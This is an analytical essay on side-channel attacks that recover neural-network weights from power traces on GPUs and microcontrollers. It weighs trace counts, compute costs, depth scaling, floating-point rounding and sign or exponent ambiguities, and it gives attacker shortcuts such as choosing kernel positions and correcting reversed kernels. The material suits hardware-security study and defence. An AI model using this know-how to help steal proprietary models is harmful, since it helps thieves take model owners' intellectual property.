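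An attacker who wants to finish sooner can divide the work on a single weight. BarraCUDA's program splits it by candidate, by time point and by groups of traces. Splitting the traces works because the correlation coefficient depends only on a few running totals. Each GPU can calculate these totals for its share of the traces, and the attacker then combines them. The fixed order is therefore unlikely to be a serious limit for anyone with enough computing power to recover every weight.

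### Storing the traces

A trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano has 400,000 samples. At one byte per sample, 20 million traces of that one layer take up 8 terabytes. The 8-bit attack on the Orin Nano used at most 3 million traces of 150,000 samples each, or 450 gigabytes.

The attacker has to keep the traces because the program goes back to them for every new weight in a sum, but it uses only part of each trace. At 32 samples per weight, the relevant data come to 640 megabytes for one weight and at most about 550 gigabytes for the 864 weights in the first layer. Before deleting the rest, the attacker has to align the traces and know which moments to keep.

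The attacker can also save storage by working on one layer at a time, deleting its traces before recording new ones for the next. That gives up the main advantage of measurement, which is that it has to be done only once. At ten days per layer, an eight-layer network would need 80 days of recording.

Eight terabytes fit on a single large hard drive, so storage is a minor problem at BarraCUDA's scale, but it would become a serious one with many more traces. The 4 billion traces estimated earlier for a working copy of the eight-layer network at a realistic noise level would take up 1.6 petabytes per layer if each were as long as BarraCUDA's.

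### A cheaper rate from noise-free traces

Qaiss and colleagues provide a second, much lower figure for the computing time per weight. Their simulated attack on ResNet-18, a widely used image network with about 11 million weights in 21 layers, used 200,000 noise-free traces and took about 2,400 GPU-hours. An eight-GPU server of similar power costs $17.274 an hour, so the run would cost more than $5,000. The attack still failed in the second-to-last layer.

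The simulated attack took about 0.8 seconds per weight, roughly 460 times less than BarraCUDA's 6 minutes. BarraCUDA took longer because it used up to 100 times as many traces and checked 32 time points instead of one, which by the formula makes up to 3,200 times as many steps. The simulated attack was probably slower per step, although its running time also includes other work, such as calculating the inputs to each layer.

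If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, an attack at this rate would cost about $0.6 million for 1.24 billion weights and about $80 million for 175 billion. Both figures assume two conditions that a real attack on a large model would not meet, so they are not forecasts of what such an attack would cost.

Accounting for the missing noise would raise the cost. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated BarraCUDA's noise level, they used 12.24 million traces, about 61 times as many as in the ResNet-18 run. With that many traces, recovering 1.24 billion weights would cost about $36 million, and recovering 175 billion would cost about $5 billion. Even 12.24 million traces were too few for the first layer of a trained network.

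The eight-layer network gives an idea of what analyzing enough traces might cost. With 4 billion traces, each weight would take about 4.4 hours at the speed of the ResNet-18 run. All 550,000 weights would take about 270 GPU-years and cost 5 million dollars. The cost would be higher if the number of traces grew faster than the square of the noise.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of depth. It multiplies a fixed cost per weight by the number of weights, but deeper layers need more traces, and each extra trace raises the cost of every weight the attacker recovers with it. ResNet-18 has 21 layers, while GPT-3 has 96 Transformer layers, each with several layers of weights. Even without noise, 80 million dollars would probably not be enough to recover every weight of GPT-3.

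### Is computation the main obstacle?

Horvath and colleagues write in *Kraken* that full-model extraction remains difficult largely because calculating every weight takes so much computing power. This follows from their assumption in *BarraCUDA* that later layers would need the same number of traces, since the attack assumes nothing about a layer's inputs. If that were true, one good set of traces would be enough for the whole network, and only the computation would remain.

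Computing is also the easiest part of the attack to speed up. BarraCUDA's program was already 5 to 10 times as fast as an existing one for ordinary processors, but it could probably be much faster. Even with 20 million traces, 6 minutes per weight is only 63 billion steps a second. The GPU used for that timing, an RTX 3080, can in theory do about 15 trillion multiplications and additions of this kind a second. No real program reaches the theoretical limit, and this one also has to calculate predictions and load data. But a program that ran at a tenth of the limit would need about 15 seconds per weight instead of 6 minutes.

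The time for 8-bit weights supports the same conclusion. Testing 256 candidates instead of 35,330 should take less than 3 seconds for the same number of traces, but the calculation took 5 minutes. Most of that time may have gone into something other than testing candidates, such as loading the traces, or the program may have done unnecessary work. In either case, 5 minutes is a poor guide to how fast an attack on 8-bit weights could be.

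Attackers can also test fewer candidates. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered every bit of a 32-bit weight on a microcontroller without trying all of the roughly 2.1 billion possible values between −2 and 2. They searched in three stages:

1. They tested 40,001 values spaced 0.0001 apart. At this stage, they predicted the signal from only the 17 leading bits of the product, so that a value close to the true weight would still score well. They kept the six best.
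2. They tested 201 more closely spaced values around each of the six, using 23 bits.
3. They took the best result and tested 22,550 exact 32-bit values, using all the bits. These included its nearest neighbours as well as versions with the opposite sign or multiplied by a power of two, which are hard to tell apart from the true weight.

This gives about 64,000 candidates, 34,000 times fewer than a full search would test. With 263 traces or more, the attack found the exact weight in all 100 repetitions.

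Fillo and colleagues worked under much easier conditions than an attacker on a GPU would. They targeted only the first weight of the first layer, after recording 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board. Their signal was also very strong, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.93. In the first stage, the bits that the prediction ignores add noise, which an attacker on a GPU could hardly tolerate. The method would also save less computation on 16-bit weights, since they have only about 35,000 candidates each. It might be most useful for the 32-bit biases in BarraCUDA's 8-bit network, which Horvath and colleagues left out because they lacked the computing resources to search for them.

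Averaging traces also reduces the computation. In Kraken's experiment on a language model, Horvath and colleagues recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 different inputs, and averaged the traces for each input. The program then had to process only the 4,000 averages, which contain much less noise than the individual traces. The attacker still has to make all 2 million recordings, and using fewer different inputs makes it harder to distinguish two candidates that predict the same signal for most inputs.

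A combined hundredfold saving in computation looks arithmetically plausible to me, but nobody has demonstrated it for a whole network.

It would lower the cost to about $11,000 for EfficientNet-B0, $2.7 million for a model with 1.24 billion weights, and $380 million for one with 175 billion. Hardware that did ten times as much computing per dollar would cut each of these costs by a further factor of ten.

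But faster computing doesn't add information to the traces. In the noisy simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, wrong candidates often had the highest correlation, and a faster GPU would only have found them sooner. To find the correct candidates, the attacker needs more traces or a better way of using them. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that more traces and better measurements will be enough, and call for new attack techniques.

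The ResNet-18 run is less clear-cut. Qaiss and colleagues think more traces might have led to a full recovery, but they describe the computing cost as prohibitive. By the formula, ten times as many traces would have cost about $52,000. That is a lot for one university experiment but would not stop a company, so computation was the obstacle mainly because of the budget.

Kraken's claim therefore looks wrong for networks with up to tens of millions of weights. A well-funded attacker could pay for the computation but would fail because the traces are too noisy or too few. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, computation would be a serious obstacle even if the attacker had enough clean traces.

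### Compared with the cost of training

An attacker who could train an equally good model for less would have little reason to steal one. Horvath and colleagues write in *Kraken* that training a network can cost up to tens of millions of dollars. At BarraCUDA's rate, the analysis for a model of 175 billion weights would cost $38 billion, roughly a thousand times as much. Even at the noise-free rate, it would cost $80 million, which is not clearly less than the cost of training.

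Prices depend partly on how well each program uses its GPUs, so it helps to compare the arithmetic too. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 1.8 trillion operations per weight. Each of BarraCUDA's 23 trillion steps is a multiplication and an addition, which makes about 45 trillion operations, 25 times the per-weight figure for GPT-3's training. The noise-free attack on ResNet-18 needed about 14 billion operations per weight, less than 1% of the GPT-3 figure.

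Whether stealing the weights takes less arithmetic than training the model thus depends mostly on the number of traces. With 35,000 candidates and 32 time points, an attack on a model like GPT-3 would take as much arithmetic as training at about 800,000 traces. If the attacker knew the exact moment for each weight, and so needed only one time point, the attack would reach that amount at about 25 million traces.

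For small networks, the comparison is even less favourable to the attacker. One modern GPU can train ResNet-18 to classify the 50,000 small training photographs in these experiments within a few hours, while the incomplete attack took 2,400 GPU-hours. But this comparison assumes that the attacker has the photographs. A company's model may be valuable because it was trained on medical scans or factory images that nobody else can collect, and a thief might then be willing to use far more computation than the owner did.

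## Why do deeper layers need more measurements?

The cost estimates so far used the same number of traces for every layer, so they are accurate only if deeper layers are as easy to attack as the first. Horvath and colleagues note that BarraCUDA's method works if the attacker knows the inputs to each multiplication and those inputs vary from trace to trace. In the first layer, the attacker meets both conditions by feeding in different pictures. In deeper layers, the attacker has to calculate the inputs using the weights recovered so far, and how much those inputs vary depends on how the earlier layers transformed the pictures.

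### Each layer depends on the ones before it

An attacker can calculate the inputs to the fifth layer only after recovering the first four layers, at least approximately. Fillo and colleagues chose the first weight of the first layer partly for this reason, because there the attacker picks the input that the chip multiplies by the weight.

Qaiss and colleagues tested the whole chain in a noise-free simulation. Their main target was the small eight-layer network, which has six convolutional layers and two dense ones and correctly classifies 84.45% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attack calculated its next inputs from its own earlier results, even when those were wrong. The researchers did not try to recover the parameters of the batch normalisation steps, which rescale the values between layers, so a real attacker would have somewhat more to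 do.

Even with 150,000 traces, the attack got some weights wrong, but the errors were spread unevenly across the layers rather than increasing from each layer to the next. The attack recovered the first layer perfectly with relatively few traces. As the researchers added traces, the error rate fell slowly in layers 2, 4 and 7 and quickly in layers 3 and 5, and the last layer soon had no errors. Rounding and ReLU remove many small errors before they reach the next layer, though a layer where the attack fails outright does much more damage. The build-up of small errors does not seem to be the main reason deep networks need so many traces.

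### Why the inputs have to vary

CPA compares patterns across inputs, so an input that never changes provides no information. Suppose the first weight in a sum has an input that is 0 in some pictures and 1 in the rest, and the Hamming weight model holds. For any candidate weight, the predicted signal is 0 bits for the first group and a fixed number of bits for the second. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so every non-zero candidate fits perfectly, and collecting more such traces doesn't help tell them apart.

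A third input value, say 3, helps a little. For inputs 0, 1 and 3, the predictions are 0, 2 and 2 bits for a weight of 3 and 0, 2 and 4 bits for a weight of 5, so the attacker can now tell 3 from 5. But the predictions for a weight of 9 are also 0, 2 and 4 bits, so the attacker needs a fourth input value to tell 9 from 5. With an input of 5, the predictions are 3 bits for a weight of 5 and 4 bits for a weight of 9.

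Later weights in a sum are easier in this respect because the previous partial sum also varies, and adding the same number to different totals changes different bits. But a trace with a zero input carries no information about the weight, because the total stays the same whatever the weight is. If only a fraction p of the pictures give a non-zero input, the attacker needs about 1/p times as many traces. For example, if an input is non-zero in one picture out of a thousand, only about five of 5,000 traces are useful.

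This could make the number of traces grow exponentially with depth. If p halved with every layer, the attacker would need twice as many traces for each layer as for the one before it.

### How a trained classifier loses variety

A classifier assigns thousands of different pictures to a few labels, so it has to discard most of the differences between them somewhere. Qaiss and colleagues cite *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) for this. It describes how, late in training, pictures of the same class come to produce nearly the same internal values, an effect known as neural collapse. But this result is about how the values change during training, and it doesn't establish that variety falls from each layer to the next.

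*A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2022) did measure the change from layer to layer, comparing how widely the pictures of one class spread with the distance between classes. In trained networks, this ratio fell by a roughly constant factor per layer, halving about every three and a half layers in one 20-layer network. This resembles the exponential mechanism above, but the ratio can also fall because the classes move further apart, which would not hurt CPA.

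Other measurements don't show a steady decline either. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) found some collapse in most layers, and usually more in deeper ones, but almost all the reduction in spread within classes happened in the shallower layers. Some researchers estimate the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the data vary. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers raised this number and the final ones lowered it. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) reports that the same rise and fall is typical of networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found a similar drop toward the end of VGG-19, where the internal data shrank to about as many independent directions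 as there were classes. In ResNet-34, however, the number jumped up again at layer 29.

The share of zeros is more relevant to CPA than these measures, because the attacker works on one weight at a time and needs variety in the one input that weight multiplies. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) reports that non-zero ReLU outputs became rarer from input to output in three of four networks, with a less clear trend in the fourth. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021) reports that in a ResNet-18 with a fifth of its weights removed, zeros made up 29% of the outputs in the first of its four stages and 65.5% in the last.

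But going from 71% non-zero values to 34.5% would only double the number of traces. An increase of ten times or more must come from particular inputs that are almost always zero. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017) suggests why these exist. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in all pictures, while deep layers may respond to features that only some classes have. With ten equally common classes, an input that is non-zero only for some trucks is zero in more than nine pictures out of ten.

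Pooling may also explain why the small network's third and fifth layers were easier than its second and fourth. Both come directly after a pooling step, which keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values. If each value were zero 60% of the time, independently of the others, the largest of the four would be zero only 13% of the time. The seventh layer also follows a pooling step but was still hard. It is a dense layer with 2,048 inputs, so rounding has far more chances to hide small differences between candidates.

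### How many traces each network took

Qaiss and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and VGG-11, another common image network, in the same way. Both networks also classified the CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives the number of noise-free traces needed for functional recovery with the Hamming distance model and, for AES, the number needed to recover the exact key.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Accuracy of the original | Traces needed |
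|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

AES counts as one layer here because the attacker targets only its first round, where the inputs are known and can be completely random. The 16 key bytes used in that round are the whole key, so the attacker doesn't need to target later rounds. AES is therefore a useful comparison for the first layer of a network but not for the later ones.

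The most informative comparison is between VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which have similar numbers of weights, equally large kernels and almost the same accuracy. ResNet-18 still needed more than ten times as many traces. The number of weights would be an unlikely cause even if it differed, because all the weights in a layer share the same traces. The two networks differ mainly in depth, though ResNet-18 also has shortcuts that add one layer's output to a later layer's.

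The difference between the small network and VGG-11 is harder to interpret. VGG-11 has kernels four times as large, and it normalises values before ReLU, so the zeros from ReLU reach the next layer as zeros. The small network normalises after ReLU, which turns most of those zeros into some other fixed number that still changes the partial sum. The small network may therefore be easier for reasons that have little to do with depth. The leakage model also matters a lot. With Hamming weight instead of Hamming distance, the small network needed 20,000 traces, as many as VGG-11 needed with Hamming distance.

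### Is the growth exponential?

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Their most detailed evidence comes from VGG-11, where approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

These four numbers look exponential, since each is at least double the one before, but 20,000 traces were enough for the whole network. If the doubling had continued, the eleventh layer alone would have needed 256,000. From the fifth layer to the eleventh, the requirement rose at most fourfold, or about 26% per layer. Part of the gap may come from a looser standard for the whole network, because a copy can work well even if the attack gets many weights in one layer wrong. The numbers also look like round values that the researchers happened to test, so the fifth layer may have needed little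 more than 2,000 traces. Even so, steady doubling is hard to reconcile with the result for the whole network.

Comparing whole networks doesn't settle the question. There are only two known requirements, 5,000 traces for 8 layers and 20,000 for 11, and a lower limit for ResNet-18. Many curves pass through two points:

| Type of growth | Prediction for 21 layers | Prediction for 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
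| Linear (5,000 more per layer) | 70,000 | 465,000 |
| Power law (depth to the power of 4.35) | 330,000 | 300 million |
| Exponential (fourfold every three layers) | 2 million | 10^22 |

If depth was what made ResNet-18 harder, the failure at 200,000 traces rules out the straight line. It fits the other two equally well. Counting ResNet-18 as 18 layers deep wouldn't rule out exponential growth either, because the prediction would then be about 500,000 traces. That count may be fairer, since the other three layers are presumably the small ones on its shortcuts, which run alongside the main path.

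The three networks are decent evidence that the number of traces grows faster than depth. But we can't use them to predict how many traces a hundred-layer network would need, because at that depth the power law and the exponential differ by a factor of tens of trillions. A better test would be to attack several networks of the same design but different depths, such as VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, and record how many traces each layer needs.

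### Why random networks mislead

BarraCUDA's target had random weights, but trained weights are not random the way good cipher keys are. Qaiss and colleagues filled the small network with random weights in two ways and attacked both versions with 10,000 noise-free traces. In each case, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, whereas it got much further with the trained weights.

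The first version used BarraCUDA's method of drawing weights evenly between −5 and 5. These weights have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so a layer that adds up 288 products typically produces totals about 49 (2.9 × √288) times as large as its inputs. ReLU reduces this somewhat. Ignoring pooling and normalisation, typical totals in the first four layers are roughly 9, 300, 10,000 and 500,000. The largest number the 16-bit format can hold is 65,504, which is consistent with the researchers' observation that values overflowed from the fourth layer on. Once most values have overflowed, different pictures no longer give later layers different inputs.

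The second version drew much smaller weights, using the default settings of PyTorch, a popular programming library, so the values shrank towards zero instead. By a similar calculation, each layer reduces the values by a factor of about 2.4, so after six layers they are about 200 times smaller.

In both versions, the deep layers are hard to attack because the network is untrained, so this is weak evidence about trained networks, which are the ones someone would want to steal. He and Su found that the steady change from layer to layer appears only with training, and that before training the spread within classes can grow with depth. Random networks can also make an attack look easier than it would be on a trained network, as may have happened with BarraCUDA.

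### Which pictures to use

Attackers usually feed in random numbers because that works well against ciphers. Qaiss and colleagues compared random pixels with four sets of pictures, one from CIFAR-10 and three from CIFAR-5M, a collection of five million similar pictures. They used 10,000 noise-free traces for each type of input. Random pixels gave the most errors in every layer except the second, and the gap widened with depth.

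The researchers suspect that ordinary pictures produce more varied values in deep layers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They fed networks pictures increasingly unlike the training data, for example by rotating handwritten digits or adding noise to photographs. The more unusual the picture, the weaker the signal in the later layers, and the weakening grew from layer to layer. The remaining signal came mostly from the biases, which are the same for every picture. Training adapts the weights to patterns common in the training data, and unusual pictures contain less of those patterns.

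Kang and colleagues found that the effect did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that some networks do the opposite and produce ever larger outputs as the inputs become more unusual. But it accepts the finding for networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as pictures.

From the fifth layer on, pictures that the small network usually got wrong were also less useful to the attacker. The pictures it classified most reliably were about as useful as ordinary ones. These results fit the explanation by Kang and colleagues better than the one based on neural collapse. If collapse were the main problem, the most reliably classified pictures should have been the least useful, because they ought to lie closest to the typical values for their class.

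An attacker therefore needs thousands of different pictures of the kind the network normally handles. Recording the same picture many times adds no variety, so the 20,000 traces for VGG-11 require 20,000 different pictures. Collecting that many is easy for everyday photographs but could be difficult for medical scans. The need for normal pictures also conflicts with the methods for 8-bit weights on GPUs, which set three of every four inputs to zero. This makes the first layer easy to attack, but it may make deeper layers harder because the resulting pictures are very unlike the training data.

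### Choosing a better position in the picture

In convolutional layers, the attacker can get more varied inputs from traces they already have. Each kernel slides across the picture, so every weight multiplies many different inputs during a single run. BarraCUDA used only one fixed position, as did the simulations of the small network described above. A weight's input at that position might be zero in almost every picture, while its inputs at other positions vary much more.

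Qaiss and colleagues chose a separate position for each weight. They used the recovered layers to calculate the inputs at every position, counted the distinct values at each across all the traces, and picked the position with the most. This method only approximates the best choice, which also depends on the partial sums and the unknown weight.

On VGG-11, the attack failed with a fixed position even when it used 40,000 traces, but with a chosen position the copy reached the original's accuracy of 92.78%. Choosing positions also helped against the small network when the researchers added noise. On ResNet-18 it improved the results, but the attack still failed near the end of the network.

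Pooling shrinks the picture, so the attacker has fewer positions to choose from in deeper layers. In the small network, the first two layers apply each kernel at 1,024 positions, while the fifth and sixth apply it at only 64. A dense layer uses each weight once per picture, which leaves the attacker no choice of position. On a real chip, the attacker would also have to find the moment in the trace that corresponds to each chosen position. The simulation omits this step, which could take considerable work on a GPU.

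## Can the exact weights be recovered, and does an attacker need them?

Varied inputs help the attacker tell candidate weights apart, but rounding can still make two similar weights produce the same stored sum for many inputs. Networks on GPUs often compute with low-precision floating-point numbers, and an addition in such a format can drop the digits in which two weights differ. Because of this, Qaiss and colleagues could not recover every weight of their small network exactly, even from 150,000 noise-free traces, although 5,000 were enough to make a copy that worked as well as the original.

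### How 16-bit numbers round

A 16-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, five bits for the exponent and ten bits for the significand. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^e × 1.f

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent and 1.f is the significand, which runs from 1 to just under 2. The number 6.5, for example, is 2² × 1.625.

Ten bits allow 1,024 different significands, so the format has 1,024 values between 1 and 2 and another 1,024 between 8 and 16. Neighbouring values are therefore about 0.00098 apart in the first range and 0.0078 apart in the second. When the result of a calculation falls between two of these values, the processor rounds it to the nearer one.

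Suppose the partial sum has reached 8.0 and the next input is 0.01. A weight of 0.30 adds 0.0030 and a weight of 0.31 adds 0.0031. The next representable value above 8.0 is 8.0078, so both results round back to 8.0 and the chip stores the same bits. An attacker can't tell the two weights apart from this trace with any leakage model. Every weight between about −0.19 and 0.39, or about three quarters of the 35,330 candidates, leaves the sum at 8.0.

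Another picture may distinguish the two candidate weights. If the input is 1 instead of 0.01, the stored sums are 8.297 and 8.3125. Without noise, the attacker needs only one trace with this input to rule out the wrong weight.

Adjacent 16-bit weights are much harder to tell apart than 0.30 and 0.31. The next 16-bit value above 0.30 is only 0.00024 away, while adjacent 16-bit sums near 8 are 32 times as far apart. With inputs of around 1, the two weights therefore give different sums for only about one input in 32.

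### How often neighbouring weights collide

Qaiss and colleagues define a collision as a case where a weight and its immediate neighbour give the same result for an input. They tested 10,000 inputs on the small network, and on average about 25% produced a collision after the multiplication, before the chip adds the previous partial sum.

A decimal format with three digits shows why multiplication can cause collisions. With an input of 1.30, the neighbouring weights 7.41 and 7.42 give products that round to 9.63 and 9.65. With an input of 1.50, both products round to 11.1, because a product above 10 needs one of the three digits for the tens. Products of weights with large significands cross such boundaries more often, and the researchers did find more collisions for these weights.

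Addition causes further collisions. The first weight in a sum has no previous partial sum, so only the multiplication can cause a collision. At the second weight, the collision rate was already about 50%, and addition caused roughly half of that. The rate rose with each further weight and approached 100% late in the sum.

The rate rises because partial sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, and the gaps between representable numbers are wider for larger numbers. If the products are similar in size and have random signs, a sum of 2,048 of them is typically about 45 times as large as a single product. Near the end of such a sum, neighbouring weights would then give different totals for only about one input in 45. If the partial sum's exponent exceeds the product's by more than 10, the two weights always collide.

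If only one input in 45 were useful, more than 3,000 of the 150,000 traces would still be useful. Rounding in a long sum therefore can't explain the remaining errors unless the inputs also have another problem, such as being very small or almost always the same. When candidates tied on every trace, the program selected the largest.

With noise, even the ordinary cases require many traces. The earlier formula for close rivals gives a rough estimate if we assume that when two sums differ, they differ by a bit or two. At the noise level estimated for BarraCUDA, separating two neighbours takes about 26 million traces if their sums differ for half of the inputs, and about 600 million if they differ for one input in 45.

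These collision rates apply to chips that keep the running total in 16 bits, as the Jetson Nano did in the attack by Horvath and colleagues. Some GPU programs, such as the language model in *Kraken*, multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits. The gap between adjacent representable numbers near 8 is then only about a millionth, so the addition should cause far fewer collisions.

### Why Hamming distance works better

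The leakage model may predict the same signal for two candidates even if they give different sums. Qaiss and colleagues found that this happens less often with Hamming distance than with Hamming weight, because Hamming distance also depends on the previous partial sum, which changes from picture to picture.

Suppose two candidates would give the sums 5 (101) and 6 (110). Both sums have a Hamming weight of 2, so the Hamming weight model can't separate the candidates on that trace. Whether the Hamming distance model can separate them depends on what the register held before. If it held 4 (100), one bit changes in either case. If it held 1 (001), one bit changes for a sum of 5 and three bits change for a sum of 6.

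When two sums are immediate neighbours and their bits are otherwise random, they have the same Hamming weight 25% of the time, but their Hamming distances from a random earlier value are equal only about 15% of the time. In the small network, using Hamming distance instead of Hamming weight cut the number of traces needed for a working copy from 20,000 to 5,000, even though the difference looks modest for a single trace.

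The Hamming distance model has no advantage over the Hamming weight model at the first weight of a sum, because the previous partial sum is zero, which makes the two models identical.

### Reversed signs

Some wrong candidates, such as those with the right magnitude but the wrong sign, are far from the true weight and still fit the traces almost perfectly.

In the first section's example, the weights 3, 2 and 4 gave the partial sums 3, 13 and 21. Negating every weight gives −3, −13 and −21. In floating point, a number and its negative differ only in the sign bit, so each Hamming weight goes up by 1. A constant offset doesn't change the correlation coefficient, so both sets of weights fit equally well. Hamming distance can't distinguish them either, because after the first step the sign bit stays the same from one partial sum to the next.

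This works only if no input is negative. With inputs of both signs, the partial sums would be positive for some pictures and negative for others, so the offset would no longer be constant. An input of zero also helps a little, since a product of zero has the same Hamming weight whatever the sign of the weight. But when Qaiss and colleagues added thousands of zeros, the two predictions still had a correlation above 0.998. The difference between them is enough to determine the sign in a noise-free simulation but too small for a real attack.

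ReLU never outputs a negative number, so any layer that takes its inputs straight from ReLU has this problem. In the small network, only the last layer does. The other layers normalise the values after ReLU, so they receive inputs of both signs. Each of the last layer's ten kernels calculates the score for one class. If the attacker recovers the truck kernel with its signs reversed, the copy gives trucks a low truck score and consistently mislabels them. It may also give other pictures a high truck score.

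This happened in the attacks with 6,000 and 7,000 traces, whose copies were clearly less accurate than the one from 5,000. More traces didn't prevent it, perhaps because small errors in earlier layers were enough to change such a close decision. The attacker can easily fix it by running a few labelled pictures of each class through the copy, looking for a class that the copy nearly always gets wrong, reversing the signs in the corresponding kernel and testing again.

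VGG-11 and ResNet-18 normalise before ReLU, so every layer after the first has non-negative inputs. Labelled pictures are little use in the middle of a network, where a kernel doesn't belong to a particular class, so Qaiss and colleagues used the next layer instead. A kernel with the wrong sign feeds wrong values into one channel of that layer, and the weights that multiply this channel then show a much lower correlation than they should. The attacker can try both signs and keep the one that gives the higher correlation. Each kernel affects its own channel, so the attacker doesn't need to test every combination of signs in a layer. The researchers used this method on noise-free traces, and noise would make the difference in correlation harder to see.

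### Wrong exponents

A candidate can also have the right significand but the wrong exponent, which makes it too large or too small by a factor of two, four or eight. As the first section described, these candidates are hard to rule out for the first weight in a sum.

Fillo and colleagues found the same problem on a real microcontroller. The true weight was 1.43, and after the first stage of the search, the six best candidates were close to that weight, its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, and its negative. In the final stage, the true weight outscored its 1,024 nearest neighbours after seven traces, but a candidate 256 times too small stayed ahead until trace 446. The traces came in an unlucky order, since 73 randomly chosen traces were enough in 88% of repetitions.

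Close neighbours were easy to rule out here because the attack targeted a single 32-bit product, with no large partial sum in which the difference between them could be lost to rounding. In the long 16-bit sums on a GPU, the neighbours are the harder candidates to rule out, and exponents are mainly a problem at the start.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) handles exponents by recovering a 32-bit weight in parts. It finds the highest correlation among the candidates with each possible exponent, then compares these values across exponents. The comparison shows how close the second-best exponent is to the best, but it doesn't add any information that would help tell the two apart.

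The second weight helps the attacker determine the first weight's exponent. If the attacker has chosen the wrong exponent, the first partial sum has the wrong size. Adding the second product then makes the predicted significand wrong as well, so the predictions for the second step no longer match the traces. Horvath and colleagues therefore recommend recovering the first two weights together. This means testing 65,536 pairs for 8-bit integers, but it would mean testing about 1.2 billion for 16-bit floating-point weights.

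An attacker could probably test far fewer pairs. The candidates that are hard to tell apart share a significand, so keeping that significand with all 18 possible exponents and both signs should be enough. Pairing these 36 versions with every candidate for the second weight gives about 1.3 million pairs. Nobody has tested this shortcut on a noisy GPU, and it would fail if noise made the attacker choose the wrong significand as well.

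### A working copy from 5,000 traces

With 5,000 noise-free traces and the Hamming distance model, the copy of the small network matched the original's accuracy of 84.45% on the CIFAR-10 test images. Qaiss and colleagues tried up to 20,000 traces and found no further improvement. An exact copy would take more than thirty times as many traces.

Two networks with equal accuracy can still behave differently, since they could make the same number of mistakes on different pictures. A second test measured in more detail how the copy responds to its input. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes, usually too slight for a person to notice, that make a network give the wrong answer. An attacker finds these changes by using the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the network's output. A standard method changes the picture in many small steps, each in the direction that makes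 the correct answer less likely.

The researchers took 75 steps for each picture and allowed every colour value to change by at most 5 on a scale of 255. They built adversarial examples in three ways and tried them all on the original network:

- from an exact replica of the original, which is the best case for the attacker
- from the copies recovered through the simulated side channel, after correcting reversed signs
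- from a surrogate, a separate network that they trained on CIFAR-10 themselves

The examples from the recovered copies fooled the original about as often as those from the exact replica. Reaching this success rate took no more traces than matching the original's accuracy, with either leakage model. The surrogate's examples fooled the original less often, even though the surrogate was trained on the same image dataset. This is good evidence that the recovered copies resemble the original in more than accuracy, because the method that generates the examples relies on fine details of how the output changes with each pixel.

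Both tests used ordinary or slightly altered photographs, so the copy may behave differently on unusual inputs. For example, the copy of VGG-11 reached full accuracy even though the attack recovered few of the weights in the second-to-last layer exactly. Some of that layer's weights multiply inputs that were zero in every picture, so they left nothing in the traces and don't matter for normal use. But if an unusual picture made one of those inputs non-zero, the copy would use an arbitrary weight instead of the true one.

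### Why small errors fade

A copy with thousands of slightly wrong weights can work because the network's calculations remove many of the errors. Rounding removes some of them. If a partial sum should be 1.0 and an earlier mistake makes it 1.001, adding 7.5 gives 8.5 in both cases, because the next value the number format can represent after 8.5 is 8.508, so 8.501 rounds down. ReLU removes other errors by replacing negative numbers with zero, so a correct total of −2 and a copy's total of −1.9 both become zero.

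Qaiss and colleagues tracked how often the copy's internal values differed from the original's. Errors became less common after ReLU and normalisation, where each output depends on a single input, and more common after convolutions and pooling, where one wrong input out of several can change the result. The error rate includes differences of any size, so a rise doesn't mean that the copy is getting much worse.

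Errors also fade while the attack is still running. The researchers changed one weight in a 576-weight kernel to an adjacent value and compared the later partial sums with the correct ones. Within a few steps, more than 80% of the sums matched the correct ones again. Errors introduced later in the kernel disappeared even more often, probably because the sums were larger by then.

This limits backtracking, in which an attacker who finds that later weights fit poorly returns to an earlier weight and tries the second-best candidate. If the partial sums soon return to their correct values after a mistake, the next weights fit just as well as before, and the attacker has no sign of the mistake.

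*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* takes the opposite view, warning that errors in early weights distort deeper layers, so the attacker needs high accuracy from the start. Whether an error spreads depends largely on its size. Rounding can remove a difference in the last digit, but it can't remove a reversed sign or an exponent that makes a weight four times too large. Those larger errors reach the next layer, so the attacker can use that layer to find reversed kernels. Returning to an earlier decision can therefore fix a few large mistakes, but it helps very little when there are many small ones.

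A noisy attack makes both kinds of mistake. The experiment with the 576-weight kernel changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, so we can infer little from it about a layer in which most weights are wrong.

### Which attackers need exact weights?

An attacker doesn't need exact weights to use a stolen model, sell a product that contains it, or fool the original with adversarial examples. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that approximate recovery is enough for most purposes. Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024) write in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* that most of the literature already aims for approximate recovery, because noise makes the exact values hard to determine.

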